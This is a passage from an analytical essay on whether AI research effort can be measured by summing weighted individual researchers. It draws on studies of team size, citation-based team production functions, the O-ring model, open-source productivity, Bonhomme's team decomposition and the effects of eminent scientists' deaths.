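Huang and Xie also proposed a new index that compares a paper with each of its references in turn and averages the results. On this index, average disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the index on papers that experts had singled out, including those behind Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. Such a paper outscored a randomly chosen ordinary paper at least 94% of the time. With the old index, the figure ranged from 79% for the Turing Award papers down to 26% for *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, well below the 50% expected by chance.

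Some of this success may arise because the new index favors famous papers. Suppose a paper cites a reference that 1,000 other papers also cite, and no paper cites both. The paper scores 0.01 if it has ten citations of its own, but 0.5 if it has a thousand. Prize-winning papers are usually famous, and larger teams' papers get more citations, so both would tend to score well whether or not they had displaced earlier work.

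The case against the old index is strong, but the case that large teams are more original is weaker.

Neither result supports weighting people by the size of their team. Ten researchers working alone might write ten papers averaging 0.19 in the time a team of ten takes to write one averaging 0.25. Huang and Xie also caution that their comparison doesn't show what adding an author to a paper would do.

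### Teams in AI papers

AI teams are growing too, especially in companies. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) counted the authors on each of about 127,000 AI preprints (papers posted online before or instead of formal publication) and used a language model to work out whether they came from universities or companies.

| Authors' employers | Average authors, 2021 | Average authors, 2025 |
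|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 3.84 | 4.77 |
| Companies only | 4.63 | 7.73 |
| Both | 5.70 | 7.01 |
| All papers, including unclassified | 4.38 | 5.55 |

The company average rose by 67%, but more than a third of the 2025 papers had no clear affiliation. When Maganur and Kejriwal allocated these papers using samples they had checked by hand, the company average rose by 55%, from 4.48 to 6.95.

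A few very long author lists probably account for much of this increase in the average. The study's standard errors imply that the standard deviation of author counts on company papers rose from about 3 in 2021 to about 24 in 2025. One paper with a thousand authors would raise the 2025 average by 0.4. The number of authors on a typical company paper may have changed much less than the average.

Most published AI research still comes from small groups. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers papers from eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT. The median paper had five authors. In a survey of 229 first authors, mostly from universities, the median project lasted 123 days and had four people who actually contributed. Even if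 all four worked on nothing else, the project took only about 1.3 researcher-years.

### Companies' share of leading models

Companies dominate much more when one counts models. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses a broader list of notable models, which Epoch AI selects for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation rates. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities made one, and companies and universities collaborated on five. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11.

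The list includes only selected models, and a model can qualify because a well-known company made it the state of the art by spending more on computing. Still, the contrast with papers is large, with about seven university-only papers for every company-only paper in Maganur and Kejriwal's data for 2025.

Davidson's forecast takes its 11% growth rate for AI researchers from the number of peer-reviewed papers. That figure mostly describes universities. If the work that leads to AGI happens mainly in a few companies, their growth is more relevant, and publications measure it poorly. But the forecast still can't leave out universities, because they train the companies' researchers and publish ideas that the companies use.

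Counting models can also mislead as a measure of research effort. The number of notable models fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025, but hardly anyone would conclude that the industry's effort had declined.

### What an author list records

Companies' reports on their models seem to give a direct count of the people involved. Google's first Gemini report, in 2023, had about 1,350 authors, and its *Gemini 2.5* (2025) had 3,295. If the number of authors measures effort, effort grew by about 75% a year.

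But an author list reflects a company's policy on credit. The initials of the first 43 names in the Gemini 2.5 report spell "Gemini models can think and get back to you in a flash", so the order of those names can't show who contributed most. The list includes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, alongside people who worked on the models every day. The report also covers several models, including the earlier Gemini 2.0 Flash.

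Other laboratories credit contributors differently. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI grouped contributors by the work they did and asked readers to cite the company. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 lists people who worked on the project for at least a fifth of its duration, and names those who worked on it for at least two-thirds as core contributors. Anthropic published its 2024 report on Claude 3 under the company's name alone. Counting named authors would therefore show no effort by Anthropic, and Meta could have raised its count by lowering the threshold to a tenth.

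Even a complete list wouldn't give researcher-years, because it doesn't show how long anyone worked. If the 3,295 people spent an average of a tenth of a year on Gemini 2.5, the total would be about 330 researcher-years, compared with about 1,650 if they averaged half a year.

### Small groups behind large models

Several ideas that Gemini 2.5 depends on came from very small groups. Its basic design is the Transformer, which eight authors introduced in 2017. It also uses a sparse mixture of experts, which runs only part of the model for each piece of text. Google cites a 2017 paper by seven authors for this method. The smaller Gemini 2.5 models learn by imitating a larger one, a technique called distillation, for which Google cites a 2015 paper by three authors.

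Noam Shazeer's record could support weighting individuals. Shazeer was an author of both the Transformer paper and the mixture-of-experts paper, and is also one of the 3,295 contributors on the Gemini 2.5 list. Counting all of them equally would miss something important about Shazeer's contribution.

Later work on an idea also tends to get less recognition than the original. *Constructing BERT Models* (Cao and Li, 2026) studied 4,208 papers related to BERT, a language model that Google introduced in 2018. Papers on later generations of the model had somewhat larger teams. The 10% of papers on the earliest generations received about 50% more citations over three years than the 10% on the latest. Being first brings citations in itself, so the difference doesn't show that the earlier researchers were better.

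The small author lists also leave out much of the effort behind the research. The Transformer, mixture-of-experts and distillation papers were written mostly by researchers at Google, who had colleagues to learn from and far more computing power than most universities could afford. People remember these papers because they succeeded. Thousands of other small groups tried ideas that did not work, and a forecast that treats past effort as failed trials has to count their work too.

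The eight people who invented the Transformer could not have built Gemini 2.5 on their own. Google trained it on several groups of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre, and hardware failures interrupted the work several times an hour. The Transformer and the chips to train it at that scale each made the other more valuable. Adding the eight inventors to Gemini 2.5's 3,295 contributors leaves out this effect, however carefully one weights each person.

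## How members' abilities combine in a team

Adding up individual weights works only if a strong researcher contributes the same amount to every team. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) tested this on 24 million research articles and 3.9 million US patents. They used a formula that allows many ways of combining members' abilities, including addition, and looked for the version that best fitted the citations each paper or patent received over eight years.

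They gave each person an index, roughly the number of citations one could expect for a paper that person wrote alone. The index is hard to estimate because many scientists rarely publish alone. Ahmadpoor and Jones used the indices to compare the abilities of co-authors with the success of their joint work, in teams of up to eight people.

### The generalized mean

For a team of *n* people with indices *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the expected number of citations is

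*β* · ((*a*₁^*ρ* + *a*₂^*ρ* + … + *a*ₙ^*ρ*) / *n*)^(1/*ρ*)

Everything after *β* is a generalized mean, an average that depends on the team exponent, *ρ*. If *ρ* is 1, it is the ordinary arithmetic mean and contributions add up. Values above 1 move the result toward the stronger members' abilities, and values below 1 move it toward the weaker members'.

The team-size factor, *β*, depends only on how many people are on the team. It is 1 for someone working alone. If it is 2 for pairs, two people with the same index can expect a joint paper to get twice as many citations as a paper either of them wrote alone.

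In every field, *ρ* was below 1. Its median was −1.49 for papers and −0.95 for patents. The median *β* for two-person teams was 2.05 for papers and 1.44 for patents. The table applies different values of *ρ* to a pair of authors with indices of 1 and 10, with *β* set to 2.05, the median for papers.

| *ρ* | Type of average | Average of 1 and 10 | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching infinity | Maximum | 10 | 20.5 |
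| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 5.5 | 11.3 |
| Approaching 0 | Geometric mean | 3.2 | 6.5 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| −1.49 | Median estimate for papers | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Approaching minus infinity | Minimum | 1 | 2.1 |

Under the harmonic mean, which is close to the estimates for both papers and patents, the pair can expect about 3.7 citations. The stronger author could expect 10 for a solo paper, so the collaboration makes the paper worse. On these figures, a joint paper is expected to do better than the stronger author's solo paper only if the partner's index is at least a third as high.

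Ahmadpoor and Jones found that in every field, teams tend to form among people with similar citation records. Very unequal teams are therefore unusual, which makes their results harder to interpret. A well-known scientist might keep the best ideas for strong colleagues, or give a student's project only a few hours. The joint paper would then do badly even if the student did nothing to hold it back. The estimates describe how results vary with membership in existing teams, and randomly assigned teams might behave differently.

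### The same people, a different total

Suppose a field has four researchers, two with an index of 10 and two with an index of 1, and they work in pairs. Their weights sum to 22 however they pair up. If each researcher works with an equal, the expected citations are 20.5 for the strong pair's paper and 2.05 for the weak pair's, or about 22.6 in total. If each strong researcher works with a weak one, the harmonic mean gives 3.7 expected citations for each paper, or 7.5 in total, which is about a third as many.

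With the arithmetic mean, both arrangements would give 22.6, so it wouldn't matter who worked with whom. Summing individual weights relies on the same assumption, so the total would not reflect an increase in effective effort if a field's best researchers moved from scattered groups into a few laboratories where they worked together.

The rule also affects whose ability matters most. The invented laboratory from the earlier aggregation example has five people with weights of 6, 2, 1, ½ and ½. Ignoring the team-size factor, its total is either the sum of those weights or five times their harmonic mean, depending on the rule.

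| Change | Sum of weights | Five times the harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4.4 |
| The strongest member improves from 6 to 12 | 16 | 4.5 |
| One of the weakest improves from ½ to 1 | 10.5 | 5.4 |

Doubling the strongest member's ability raises the sum by 60% but the harmonic total by only 1.5%. Doubling the ability of one of the weakest members raises the sum by 5% and the harmonic total by 21%. Under the harmonic rule, a forecaster who identified the field's strongest researchers and added their weights would be measuring the abilities that affect the total least.

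The team-size factor is smaller per person than per paper, as is the citation advantage that Wuchty and colleagues measured. If a joint paper takes each author as long as a solo paper would, two equally able researchers would do almost as well working separately. For patents, where the factor is 1.44, they would do 28% worse together than separately.

### Individual differences remain large

Individual researchers still differ widely. For papers, the median individual index was 1.32 and the 95th percentile was 23.07, about 17 times as high. This spread is much wider than that among the long-serving physicists in Sinatra and colleagues' study.

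How much such a researcher adds depends on their colleagues. With the harmonic mean and the same team-size factor, two median researchers can expect 2.7 citations for a joint paper. Replacing one of them with a researcher at the 95th percentile raises this to 5.1, a gain of 2.4. Replacing the other with an equally able researcher raises it to 47, a gain of 42, which is about 17 times the first gain.

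This is complementarity, in which one input is worth more when another is more plentiful or of better quality. It gives laboratories a good reason to pay heavily for outstanding people, but those people cannot be given a fixed weight, because a researcher's contribution could be 2.4 or 42 depending on who is already on the team.

### The O-ring model

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) predicted this kind of sorting long before anyone measured it in citations. It considers products that require several tasks, where a mistake in any one of them can destroy much of the product's value. The name refers to the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Exceptionally good components elsewhere in the shuttle couldn't make up for a bad seal.

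Let *q* be the share of a product's value that survives one worker's task, on average, so that a perfect worker has a *q* of 1. Leaving out machinery, the expected output of a firm with *n* workers is

*n* · *B* · *q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₙ

where *B* is output per worker if nobody makes a mistake. With ten workers who each have a *q* of 0.99, the firm gets 90% of its potential output. If they each have 0.95, it gets 60%. A difference of four percentage points per worker costs the firm a third of its output.

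According to the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory*, one of the model's two crucial assumptions is that a firm can't replace one highly skilled worker with several less skilled ones. Adding up weights implies the opposite, because two people with a weight of ½ count as much as one person with a weight of 1.

Kremer's model also explains why strong workers end up together. Suppose there are two workers with a *q* of 0.9 and two with 0.5, and each product needs two people. Pairing workers of equal *q* gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while mixing them gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A firm that already has a careful worker gains more from hiring a second one than a firm with careless workers does, so it can offer a higher wage. Kremer shows that wages rise steeply with skill, and that pay in different occupations at the same firm tends to be high or low together.

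Pay at frontier AI laboratories somewhat fits this pattern, because the colleagues of the highest earners are also very well paid. The superstar effect can explain the salaries at the top, and the O-ring model can explain why a reliable engineer is worth more working with these people than at an ordinary company. But the laboratories also have a lot of money and hire selectively, so high pay throughout the staff isn't strong evidence for the O-ring model.

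Kremer's formula resembles Shockley's explanation of individual productivity, but it multiplies across people instead of across one person's skills. It doesn't match the citation estimates exactly, because a product is the geometric mean (the case where *ρ* is 0) raised to the power *n*. Under Kremer's formula, halving any worker's *q* halves the firm's output. With the harmonic mean, halving the weaker index in a team of 1 and 10 cuts the result by 48%, but halving the stronger one cuts it by only 8%. Kremer's theory therefore explains the value of good colleagues better than it explains the extra importance of the weakest one.

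### The contrary case from open-source software

Open-source software, which volunteers and paid programmers develop in public, seemed to provide evidence that groups can be more than the sum of their members. In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They counted commits, which are saved changes to the code, over five-day periods. On average, the number of commits grew as the number of active developers to the power 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied the commits by about 2.5.

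One possible reason is that a few people do most of the work. Suppose the share of developers who contribute more than *x* is about 1/*x*^*μ*, where a smaller *μ* means a more unequal distribution. In a group of *n*, about *n*/*x*^*μ* people then contribute more than *x*. The largest contribution is around the value of *x* where this number equals 1, which is *n*^(1/*μ*). If *μ* is below 1, the largest contribution is a substantial part of the total, so the total also grows as *n*^(1/*μ*). If *μ* is above 1, the total grows only in proportion to *n*.

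If *μ* is 0.8, for example, the exponent is 1/0.8, or 1.25:

| Developers | Total output, relative to one developer | Output per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 42 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 316 | 3.2 |

In this calculation, members don't help each other, and their contributions simply add up. Larger groups do better per head because they are more likely to include an extraordinary contributor. The result counts against measuring effort by head-count, but if this is the explanation, it supports measuring effort as a sum of individual weights.

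This effect requires extreme inequality, however. Lotka's inverse-square law corresponds to a *μ* of 1, which is on the boundary, and the lognormal distribution of papers among the Brazilian fellows is less extreme than that. One person can also make only so many commits in five days, so output per head can't keep growing forever.

Sornette and colleagues also considered a second explanation, in which developers prompt one another to work. One person's commit may give others something to test, review or improve. If each commit triggers about one more on average, small bursts can turn into long chains. The team's output then isn't the sum of what its members would produce separately, because some of each person's work is a response to someone else's. The researchers didn't try to establish which explanation was right.

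### Larger teams, less output per head

Many other studies of programming teams have found the opposite. They support Brooks's law, the software engineer Fred Brooks's claim that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". New people need training, and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with. Psychologists call the more general decline in individual output as groups grow the Ringelmann effect.

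A team led by Ingo Scholtes challenged the superlinear result with a study of 58 large, popular projects, in which output per active developer fell as teams grew. Maillart and Sornette (2019), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, replied that the two groups had studied different kinds of projects. Four-fifths of the projects in the original study had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes had deliberately chosen projects with more than 50. Maillart and Sornette concluded that their own result holds only up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that Scholtes's may apply to larger projects.

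They also argued about whether commits are a fair measure. Scholtes's team had objected that every active developer must have made at least one commit, so total commits have to grow at least as fast as the number of active developers. Maillart and Sornette answered with an example in which the most active developer makes 10 commits and each further developer makes fewer. Five developers make 32 commits in total and twenty-five make 86, so five times as many developers make less than three times as many commits. The objection is therefore arithmetically wrong, although commits can still differ enormously in size and value.

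Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, repeated both analyses and found that the choice of projects explained only part of the disagreement. The two groups of researchers had also measured output and team size differently, which mattered more and had pushed their results in opposite directions.

The best evidence on large projects comes from *Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022). They selected 201 GitHub projects to represent the full range of team sizes well, from 2 people to 1,711, and used eight measures of output. Doubling team size was associated with a 22–30% fall in output per member.

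That figure compares teams whose members edit the code of the same number of colleagues and spend the same share of their edits on other people's code. Developers who edit the code of more colleagues tend to be more productive, and in teams of up to about fifty, developers edit the code of more colleagues as the team grows. Gote and colleagues argue that this can make larger teams look more productive in samples of mostly small projects, even if size itself makes people less productive.

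But if growth brings useful contacts, a forecaster interested in its overall effect should probably count them. Without the adjustment, the same study's estimates imply that doubling a team lowers output per member by 13–21%, so total output would still rise by roughly 60–75%.

*Oops!... I did it again* (2025) repeated the central analysis with four different software tools on a smaller set of projects and also found the negative relationship. This makes it less likely that the result comes from the way one tool reads a project's history. The repetition can't show why output per head falls, however. A popular project may attract hundreds of people who each fix one small problem, which lowers the average without slowing the main developers.

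Team size is also a poor guide to a particular team's productivity. Size alone explained at most 11% of the variation in Gote and colleagues' basic comparison, and output per member in small teams varied by a factor of about ten thousand. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* mentions earlier work in which projects were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and incorporated occasional contributions from the rest. How a team divides its work may matter more than its size.

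All of these projects were open-source, and Gote and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to software that companies develop privately. Denisov Blanch and Obstbaum (2024) described one company that expanded from an average of 20 people to 66 after receiving venture capital. Its output rose by only about 50%, so output per person fell by more than half, a steeper fall than in the open-source data. But this is a single case, and the new staff may have been less experienced, or the company may have been working on harder features by then.

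### Leading and supporting roles

The generalized mean ignores members' roles, so it gives the same result for a strong scientist directing a weak assistant as for a weak scientist directing a strong assistant. *Flat teams drive scientific innovation* (Xu, Wu and Evans, 2022) examines how teams divide the work, using 89,575 statements in which authors reported who had done what on a paper.

People who conceived a project also tended to design the research, supervise others, interpret the results and write the paper, and Xu and colleagues classed their roles as leading. Others supported the project directly, for example by collecting and analysing data, or indirectly, for example by commenting on drafts. About 40% of authors had leading roles, and the share was lower in larger teams.

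Most papers have no such statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to infer roles from authors' careers and publications, and applied it to 16.4 million papers. They called a team tall if fewer than half of its members were leading. The share of tall teams rose from 50% in 1950 to 70% in 2015. Their companion paper, *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams* (2022), reports a rise from 48% to 75% among papers with public funding.

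Some of this increase must come from growth in team size. Someone has to lead, so at least half of a two-person team is leading, and the team can never be tall. When three-person teams replace pairs, the share of tall teams can rise even if scientists treat their junior colleagues as they did before. The inferred shares were also only moderately accurate, correlating at 0.66 with the reported ones.

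Xu and colleagues found that flat teams, where more people lead, were more likely to produce papers that combined topics in unusual ways. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty. This was true even when the researchers compared papers by the same scientist and allowed for team size, funding and career stage. Flat teams' papers were also more disruptive, but the index used to measure this has the problems with reference lists already described. The finding about unusual combinations is based on the papers' topics, not on that index. Xu and colleagues caution that the direction of cause and effect is unclear.

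Leading authors published more papers a year when they were in tall teams, while supporting authors published fewer. A publication record therefore partly reflects whether someone had a leading role and how many people supported them. This complicates weighting individuals by quality, because promoting a researcher could raise their apparent weight, and lower other people's, without changing anyone's ability.

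### From small teams to laboratories of thousands

Teams of up to eight are a reasonable guide to individual AI projects, since the typical AI paper has fewer than eight authors. But the estimates come from citations to papers and patents, which don't cover results that a laboratory keeps secret.

Extending the formula to a whole laboratory gives strange answers. Suppose 99% of the staff have an index of 10 and the remaining 1% have an index of 0.1. The harmonic mean is then about 5, so one person in a hundred halves the result. In a laboratory of 3,000 people, only 30 would have the low index, and managers would give them less important work, have others check it, or replace them.

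Large organisations work hard to prevent weak links from stopping a whole project. Google, for example, finished training Gemini 2.5 despite frequent hardware failures. Code reviews and automatic tests similarly limit the damage from human mistakes. The O-ring model better describes faults that nobody notices until it is too late, such as an error in the training data that ruins an expensive run.

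Laboratories also divide people into smaller groups so that most of them don't have to coordinate directly. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* assumes that working together can raise output per head in small groups, but that this advantage may disappear or reverse as groups grow. Hierarchy then balances the gains from cooperation against the effort of coordinating. If this is right, a laboratory of 3,000 might be more like hundreds of connected small teams than one large team. The open-source results for projects with a thousand contributors would then overstate how much productivity per person a well-organised company loses as it grows.

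Different stages of research probably follow different rules as well. Suppose ten researchers each propose an equally good idea, and the laboratory can pursue only one. Ten engineers then build it, and each has a 95% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake, so the project succeeds 60% of the time. Replacing one researcher with somebody whose idea is three times as valuable triples the expected result. Replacing one engineer with somebody who has a 50% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake lowers the original expected result by 47%.

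How well a team chooses an idea depends on its strongest member, while building the idea depends on everyone. A single value of *ρ* for the whole laboratory would average over these stages and describe neither very well. The low values from citation data fit the building stage better, and Epoch AI's argument about superstars fits the choice of idea.

*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a theory of why some countries are so much richer than others, combines weak-link and superstar effects in one model. A problem at one point in a chain of production can hold back everything that depends on it, but among finished products that can replace one another, the best ones matter most. If AGI arrives when the first laboratory succeeds, the strongest laboratory may likewise matter more than the average one, even if its own success depends on having no weak links. A gifted researcher at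 a laboratory far behind the leader would then have little effect on when AGI arrives, unless the leader could learn from their work.

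## Whether one person's contribution can be recovered from shared output

Even if every researcher had a fixed quality weight, we would still have to measure it. Hundreds or thousands of people work together on a frontier AI model, and its performance doesn't show what each of them contributed. Economists studying co-authored papers and joint patents have tackled the same problem by using the fact that people change teams.

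### People who change teams

The economist Stéphane Bonhomme (2021), in *Teams*, begins by assuming that each person contributes a fixed amount wherever they work. The output of a team of *n* people is then

*λ*ₙ · (*α*₁ + *α*₂ + … + *α*ₙ) + *ε*

Each *α* is one person's contribution. The factor *λ*ₙ adjusts for team size and is 1 for someone working alone, and *ε* covers everything else that affects the result, including luck. This is the version of the generalized mean in which contributions add up.

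Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work in different combinations and each piece of work gets a score. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out luck and the adjustment for team size. The table gives four possible records of their work.

| Work and scores | What follows |
|---|---|
| Ana alone, 6; Ana and Ben, 10; Ben and Carla, 7 | Ana contributes 6, Ben 4 and Carla 3 |
| Ana and Ben, 10; Ana and Carla, 9 | Ben contributes 1 more than Carla |
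| Ana alone, 6; all three, 13 | Ana contributes 6, and Ben and Carla 7 between them |
| All three, 13 | The three contribute 13 between them |

In the first record, Ana's solo work shows what Ana contributed, Ana's work with Ben then shows what Ben contributed, and Ben's work with Carla shows what Carla contributed, even though Carla never worked alone or with Ana. In the third record, Ben and Carla only work together, so either of them might be responsible for all 7 points, and more joint work would never settle which.

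Luck makes the calculation much less reliable. If luck raised the score for Ana's solo work from 6 to 8, the first record would imply contributions of 8 for Ana, 2 for Ben and 5 for Carla. An error about one person causes the opposite error about their partner, so the three would seem to differ twice as much as they really do.

Bonhomme corrects for this by estimating the amount of noise and subtracting its effect. Without the correction, the variance due to individual differences among economists would look about a third larger for solo articles and almost twice as large for three-author articles. But the correction applies only to the overall variance, and each person's estimate remains noisy, so a forecaster could learn roughly how unequal researchers are and still not know which of them deserve the large weights.

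### One model from a whole laboratory

A laboratory whose entire staff works on one model is like the last row of the table. It has a single result, but each staff member's contribution is a separate unknown. A second model from the same people would improve the estimate of their total contribution but give no information about how to divide it among them.

Staff turnover helps only a little in working out what one person contributed. Suppose ten people leave a laboratory of 1,000 and thirty join before the next model. If nothing else changed, comparing the two models would show how much more the thirty contribute than the ten, but not how much any one person contributes. Measuring the contribution of each of Gemini 2.5's 3,295 contributors this way would take at least that many models, each built by a suitably different group.

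In reality, much else changes between models, as the laboratory buys more computers, collects better data and adopts other people's published ideas. Bonhomme's equation represents a team only by its members, so it has no separate term for a laboratory's equipment, software or accumulated know-how. Bonhomme says the method would need extending for settings where the firm matters, and gives research and development as an example.

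The method also ignores people's positions within a team, so it can't distinguish a researcher who improves when promoted to lead a project from one who was always that good. It also assumes that contributions stay constant, which is why Bonhomme uses only five years of data, but in AI someone may go from student to research lead in that time.

Managers inside a laboratory are better placed than outside forecasters to estimate one person's contribution, because outsiders usually see only the model. Building a large model involves many smaller experiments by changing groups of people, and a manager could compare those groups' results. But the scores would have to be comparable, and an experiment that rules out a bad idea can be worth as much as one that improves the model.

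### How much individual differences explain

Papers and patents suit the method much better. Bonhomme applied it to about 41,000 articles by 6,479 economists, published between 1995 and 1999, and scored each article by the quality of its journal. A second sample had about 29,000 American computing and communications patents by 5,547 inventors, scored by citations. Everyone in either sample had at least five articles or patents in five years, so people who publish or patent only occasionally are missing.

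The table shows how much of the variance in those scores Bonhomme attributes to each source. Sorting is the extra variation that arises because strong people tend to work with each other.

| Sample | Team size | Individual differences | Sorting | Other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1 | 33% | – | 67% |
| Economists | 2 | 19% | 17% | 51% |
| Economists | 3 | 14% | 20% | 54% |
| Inventors | 1 | 38% | – | 62% |
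| Inventors | 2 | 32% | 6% | 51% |
| Inventors | 3 | 19% | 12% | 51% |

The figures for teams add up to less than 100% because of how Bonhomme estimates the parts. The discussion in *Teams* gives 57% and 62%, before correction for noise, for the other factors in economists' joint articles. On any of these figures, more than half of the variation comes from something other than who was on the team.

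That remainder includes luck, the topic, the funding and how hard people worked on the project. Some of what the table attributes to individuals may be due to their surroundings, since Bonhomme did not use data on inventors' employers.

The individual differences are at least fairly lasting. Bonhomme grouped inventors using their patents from 1995 to 1999 and then looked at their patents from 2000 to 2005. The stronger groups still did better, though the gaps had narrowed.

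In the table, individuals' share among economists falls from 33% to 14% as teams get larger, but this could happen even if every author were as important as before. When several people work together, strong and weak members partly cancel out, so teams differ less than individuals do. The equation gives the size of this effect. Individual differences produce a variance of 32.5 in solo articles. If coauthors vary as much as solo authors, the variance should be 32.5 × 2 × 0.67², or about 29, for two authors, and 32.5 × 3 × 0.48², or about 22, for three, using Bonhomme's estimates of *λ* (0.67 and 0.48). The actual estimates are 31.7 and 22.6.

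Averaging therefore accounts for almost all of the fall in the variance. The share falls faster because the total variance in quality is higher for joint articles, at about 160 compared with 96 for solo articles. For inventors, the same calculation is close for teams of three but predicts a variance of 337 for pairs, well below the estimated 468.

A falling share does not prove that individuals matter less. Bonhomme estimates that replacing an economist with one who contributes 10 points more raises the expected score of a solo article by 10 points, a two-author article by 6.7 and a three-author article by 4.8. The gain is smaller in a team, but every author's contribution shrinks in the same proportion.

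### Strong people working together

All of this assumes that contributions add up. Bonhomme also estimated a model that drops this assumption. It sorts people into four groups and lets each combination of groups have its own average score, but it covers only solo work and pairs.

| Pair | Economists' average score | Inventors' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the top group | 23.3 | 113.0 |
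| One from the top group and one from the next | 10.1 | 53.3 |
| Two from the next group | 3.8 | 27.3 |

If two economists from the top group and two from the next each work with someone from their own group, their two articles have a total expected score of 27.1. If they form mixed pairs, the total is 20.2. For inventors, the totals are 140.3 and 106.6. The same four people score about a third more when paired within their groups, whereas adding up their weights would give the same total for both pairings.

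This agrees with Ahmadpoor and Jones's finding that strong researchers gain most from strong colleagues. But the economists' results don't fit a generalized mean very well. Economists in the lowest group wrote slightly worse solo articles than those in the second-lowest, yet did much better with a partner from the top group, averaging 11.3 compared with 4.1. Bonhomme takes this as a sign that being productive alone and in a team are partly different abilities. If so, no single number can describe a researcher's productivity, however accurately it is measured.

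The size of the effect is uncertain. Departures from simple addition explain only 1.5–2.5% of the variance for pairs of economists and 5–8% for pairs of inventors. Bonhomme argues that these departures could still matter a lot when deciding who should work with whom. In another version of the model, which also accounts for how many patents people produce and with whom, the inventors' figure falls below 1%.

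### When eminent scientists die

People usually choose their teams, and their reasons can affect the results, but a sudden death is a change to a team that nobody chose. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied what happened to the collaborators of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research.

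"Superstar Extinction" followed 5,267 scientists at American medical schools who had co-authored papers with an eminent scientist who later died. It matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose eminent co-author had not died, and weighted each scientist's papers by how often other papers cited the journal. After the death, the co-authors' weighted output fell by about 8% relative to the matched scientists. Some of that was the loss of joint papers, but their work without the eminent scientist also fell, by about 5%.

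The decline became clear only after three or four years, and output did not recover. As a check, Azoulay and colleagues gave the matched scientists random false dates for a death, repeated the analysis, and found no effect.

The loss of a skilled team member doesn't explain the fall in co-authors' output well. Close collaborators did not lose significantly more than occasional ones, and most pairs had not published together for years. The star's connections to grant committees made no clear difference either. The fall was larger for co-authors who worked on similar topics. It was about 11% when the star was among the most cited quarter of eminent scientists and about 3% otherwise, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas.

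These losses are large in total because the average star in the sample had 47 co-authors. If each lost 5% of their independent output, the combined loss would equal the independent output of more than two typical co-authors. That part of the star's contribution appears only in other people's publication records, so a quality weight calculated from the star's own papers would not include it.

But collaborators can suffer a loss that the field as a whole does not. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined the subfields of eminent life scientists who had died early. After the death, collaborators published less in these subfields, while scientists who had never worked with the deceased published more. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 452 deaths, the increase was 8.6%. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the newcomers'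 papers were especially likely to be highly cited. PBS reported that collaborators' papers in the subfield fell by about 40%, and that outsiders fully offset the decline within five years.

The two results are compatible because the 8% fall covers everything the collaborators published, while the 40% fall covers only their papers on the star's subject. They suggest that a star can be hard for collaborators to replace and still have a modest effect on how much the subfield publishes. The loss of the star also removed something that had discouraged outsiders from entering the subfield. Some of those who then entered probably gave up work elsewhere, so science as a whole may have gained less than the subfield did.

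It is unclear how much of this carries over to AI. The co-authors were mostly established scientists with their own laboratories, so the study measures help between laboratories more than a leader's effect on their own staff. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang also warn that collaboration may work differently where progress relies more on expensive equipment. When a researcher leaves a frontier AI company, the company keeps the computers, and a colleague can use them for something else.

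### Moves between AI laboratories

On the forum LessWrong, Terence Coelho asked how many of the best researchers would have to quit to halve the rate of frontier AI progress over the following year, if laboratories could hire replacements immediately. Researchers often leave laboratories, so it might be possible to estimate an answer from what happens after they leave.

Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) lists 33 publicly reported moves by 31 researchers between five leading laboratories from January 2025 to late August 2026. At least 29 of them moved only once. Software compiled the list, nobody has verified it, and it probably misses many less famous researchers.

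In principle, one could compare both laboratories before and after each move. If contributions are additive, the new laboratory should gain what the old one loses. But one person's effect would be difficult to see. In a laboratory of 1,000, somebody who does the work of twenty average colleagues contributes about 2% of the total. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang had 112 deaths and thousands of collaborators to study, and their estimate was still consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 4% to 13%.

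The timing of moves creates a bigger problem. Bonhomme's method assumes that people don't choose a team based on knowing that its current project is going unusually well. Axios reports that top researchers consider each company's prospects of leading the field when they decide where to work. A researcher who joins a laboratory shortly before it releases an excellent model may look responsible for a success that was already under way.

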